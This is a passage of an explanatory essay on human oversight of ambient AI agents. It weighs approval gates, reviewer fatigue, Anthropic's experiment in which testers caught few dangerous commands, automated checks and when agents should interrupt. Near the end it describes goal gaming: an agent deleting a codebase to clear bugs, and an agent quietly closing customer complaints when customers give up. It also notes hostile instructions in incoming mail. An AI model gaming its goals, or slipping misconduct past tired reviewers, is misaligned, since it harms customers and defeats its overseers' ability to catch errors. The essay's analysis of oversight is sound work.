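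This argument is convincing when the reviewer can see everything needed to judge the draft. Dana can tell whether a reply is too curt by reading it, but she has to open her calendar to check whether she is free at 2 p.m. Research reports are even harder to review, because one that omits the most important source can look as good as one that includes it.

### What gets past the reviewer

Chase also writes that with approval gates "you can be sure that no errant email will get sent", which is too strong. A gate ensures only that somebody approved the email. That person may not have noticed the error, and some errors never come up for approval.

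Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant writes 40 drafts a day and two of them (5%) are seriously wrong. It also labels 100 messages a day "ignore", and one of those (1%) is important. Over five days, the results depend on the reviewer as follows.

| | No review | Reviewer catches 60% | Reviewer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously wrong drafts | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong drafts sent | 10 | 4 | 1 |
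| Important messages wrongly ignored | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Even the hurried reviewer stops most of the bad emails, so review does reduce the harm they cause. But it has no effect on the number of important messages the assistant ignores (the bottom row), because ignoring a message produces no approval request. With the careful reviewer, the assistant misses five important messages for every bad email it sends.

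The user can check a sample of the ignored mail. This would miss most of the wrongly ignored messages, but it would show how common they are. At ten messages a day, the user would check 300 in a month and should find about three mistakes if the error rate is 1%, or fifteen if it is 5%. It also makes sense to check every ignored message from someone the user has written to before, since those mistakes are likely to do the most harm.

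Narrower permissions prevent some mistakes without relying on the reviewer. An assistant that can't delete mail can't lose a message permanently, and one that can write only to existing contacts can't send a confidential file to a stranger. Incoming mail can also carry hostile instructions, which is another reason to limit what the agent can do.

### How often people catch a dangerous request

The best measurements of how people review agents' requests come from coding. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve each action, and they approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That number proves little by itself, because careful reviewers would also approve 97% of the requests if that share were harmless.

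Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, a model that examines each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

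The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most approval requests with its automated check. Among sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes.

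An email reviewer would probably do better than 13.6%, because an email is in plain language and goes out under the reviewer's own name, while commands are numerous and hard to read. Claude Code users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. Some may have changed their minds, but a rejection rate that high suggests that people read plans. This supports Chase's preference for first drafts over a stream of small permissions. Still, a user who reviews 40 drafts in one sitting is close to the point where the testers were catching almost nothing.

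In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe the same problem at Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool. They say people stop reading carefully after enough requests. Cursor's remedy is also an automated reviewer, so the company has the same commercial interest as Anthropic.

An automated check could screen an ambient agent's requests too, so that the person sees only the doubtful ones. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught six dangerous commands that the automated check missed. Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might contribute much more if they saw five requests a day instead of fifty, but the experiment didn't test that. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

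### Relaxing approval as a record builds up

Experienced Claude Code users use automatic approval more than newer users but also interrupt the agent more often, according to a February 2026 Anthropic analysis summarised by jc-aiwiki. Use of automatic approval rose from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among those with at least 750. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users.

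This looks like the move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" that Chase recommended in 2024. Growing trust could explain it, but Anthropic notes, in the text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may just be changing a default setting they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been keener on autonomy from the start.

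The pattern is less reassuring for an email assistant. If Dana turns off approval, she probably won't be watching when it makes a mistake.

She could instead let the assistant confirm internal meetings without her approval while she continues to review customer emails. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* supports this approach in general terms, arguing that developers can deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy, regardless of what the agent can do.

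It is hard to know when an agent is reliable enough to relax approval. If Dana has approved 100 meeting confirmations and found no serious errors, the error rate could be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), assuming she would have noticed every error. If she catches only 60% of them, the rate could be as high as about 5%. Before relaxing approval, she should check some drafts slowly against her calendar and the original emails. A company could also plant an occasional wrong draft to test its reviewers, as Anthropic did with commands.

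### Whether asking questions earns trust

A user trusts an agent if they are willing to rely on it, and the agent is trustworthy if its work justifies that reliance. Chase's second claim is about trust. He argues that agents will feel like co-workers if they ask users questions and run ideas past them, as people do with colleagues. His example is Devin, the AI software engineer, which users can message in Slack as they would a human developer.

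Asking can also make an agent more trustworthy, because an agent that asks about a conference doesn't have to guess. But an agent might ask sensible questions about meeting times and never ask about a contract clause it has confidently misread. Its user may then trust it more than they should and review its drafts less carefully.

The most relevant user study is *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Cornell University. For one week, 16 people wrote in an editor where AI "partners" offered unprompted suggestions. A small tag appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds if the writer ignored it. Clicking the tag opened a suggestion that acknowledged what the writer seemed to be doing and then asked a question. For example, when a writer moved from general principles to examples of elite tennis players, one partner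 asked how they might introduce a specific anecdote.

Over 66 writing sessions, the participants received 1,100 suggestions and ignored 58% of them. They still rated their satisfaction at 8.16 out of 10 on average, and the ratings rose over the week. Some said that the acknowledgement made them confident that the suggestion would be relevant, and that questions left them feeling in control. But questions didn't always work. One participant pointed out that if she had missed something because she didn't know about it, the AI would have to tell her what it was.

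These results support part of Chase's claim, since the participants liked software that showed its understanding and posed questions instead of giving instructions. But the study had no comparison group, and all 16 participants worked at one large software company and already used AI for writing. They were also working on their own text, so they could judge each suggestion immediately and ignore it without consequence, whereas if Dana ignores an approval request, a customer goes without a reply. The study can't show whether people trust an agent that works out of sight, or whether that trust would be justified.

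Other studies are more mixed. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) reports that unprompted help made writing sessions feel significantly more expressive, but most other measures showed no significant difference, and participants complained about timing and control. *Jarvis* (2026) tested a speech agent that joined group discussions. Participants found it less intrusive when it "raised its hand" and waited for permission than when it simply spoke (an average "not intrusive" score of 4.70 versus 3.57). But hand-raising always came second, so participants may just have become used to the agent.

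### When an interruption is worth it

Every question and approval request takes some of the user's attention. An organises the research on this around the rule that an agent should intervene only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected burden of interrupting. The threshold therefore depends on the kind of interruption. Mutlu's example is Gmail's Smart Compose, which shows suggested words in grey as the user types. Gmail can offer suggestions freely because a wrong one barely disturbs the user, who just keeps typing.

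Approval requests take more time. If each of the assistant's 40 daily drafts takes 30 seconds to check, review takes 20 minutes a day. If two of those drafts are bad and the reviewer catches 90% of bad drafts, each one caught takes about 11 minutes of review on average. That time is well spent if the draft would have offended an important client, but not if it would have proposed the wrong room for a team lunch.

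Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, turn the rule into a formula. Their agent offers help only if

probability that the user accepts ≥ F / (F + n × M)

where F is the cost of an unnecessary interruption, M is the cost of failing to help, and n is the probability that the user needs help. Suppose failing to help is four times as bad as interrupting unnecessarily. If the user almost certainly needs help (n = 0.9), the agent should speak up when there is at least a 22% chance that the user will accept. If the user probably doesn't (n = 0.1), the agent should wait for a 71% chance.

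The formula's usefulness depends on how accurate the model's estimates are. *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge when to offer help. The test used 233 real events recorded from people's computer use, such as opening a program or searching for a tutorial. After each event, a model either proposed a task or stayed silent. A second model, trained on human judgments, judged whether a user would have accepted. On a separate set of 120 examples, the second model agreed with the human majority about 92% of the time.

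The best model scored 66.47% on F1, a measure that combines finding real needs with avoiding unwanted offers. It found nearly every need, but about half of its offers were unwanted. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, proposed a quick-start guide when a user had only opened a code editor.

Models have since improved. On the same test, Fu and colleagues' system reached an F1 of 86.61% and cut unwanted offers to 23%. DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose reasoning model, reduced them to 28% without that system, so better models account for much of the gain. But neither experiment interrupted anyone. They measure whether a single offer seems appropriate, not how a user would feel after the tenth unwanted offer that day or whether that user would still trust the agent.

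Chase's advice to ask instead of guessing also has limits. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on customer service and shopping tasks with simulated users. It gave a higher penalty to questions that were hard to read or that the agent could have answered itself. Limiting the agents to between one and three questions per task cut this penalty by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of their score. The models that asked most often didn't gain the most from asking. The limit exempted mandatory confirmations, so the result suggests that agents can ask fewer questions, but not that they can safely skip approvals.

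Besides interrupting or staying silent, an agent can wait. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz included deferral in his early work on interruptions. In *Should AI agents have working hours like human employees?*, a thread on LangChain's forum, one reply recommends saving low-priority updates for a batch and interrupting only for real escalations. Batching reduces interruptions, but a long batch of approvals encourages the inattention that Anthropic measured. Sorting by priority, which Chase promised for the Agent Inbox, would help by putting the riskiest drafts first, while the reviewer is still paying attention.

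Nobody has a validated measure of whether an interruption was worthwhile. Researchers in mobile health can send prompts at random times and check whether people's behaviour improves. A general assistant has no equivalent outcome to check, so developers can't easily tell whether their agent interrupts too much or too little.

### Goals that agents can cheat on

Chase no longer writes as if the question of how agents and people should communicate is settled. In November 2026, he listed five open problems with proactive agents. The first is how to be "proactive without being annoying", because an agent that sends too little doesn't seem helpful and one that sends too much overwhelms its user. The others are deciding what to remember, coordinating parallel work, keeping an agent working towards a broad goal over a long period, and setting goals that it can't cheat on.

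The last of these is the most serious for human review. Chase expects users to find such goals very hard to write. He gives the example of an agent that is told to get rid of all the bugs in a codebase and deletes the codebase. An approval gate should stop that, since even a tired reviewer would probably notice a request to delete everything.

A less dramatic case is harder to catch. Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce the number of open customer complaints. The agent answers each complaint by politely asking for an order number and a photo, and closes the complaint if the customer doesn't reply within two days. A reviewer reads each email, finds nothing wrong and approves it. The number of open complaints falls because customers give up. The fault lies in the goal and in the pattern across hundreds of emails, but the reviewer sees only one email at a time.

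The company would have a better chance of catching the two-day rule if it reviewed the agent's plan, because the rule would appear there before any customer received an email. The company could also withhold the agent's permission to close complaints, and track something the agent isn't trying to improve, such as how many customers complain again or leave. Somebody could occasionally read a few closed complaints from beginning to end to see whether the customer's problem was solved.
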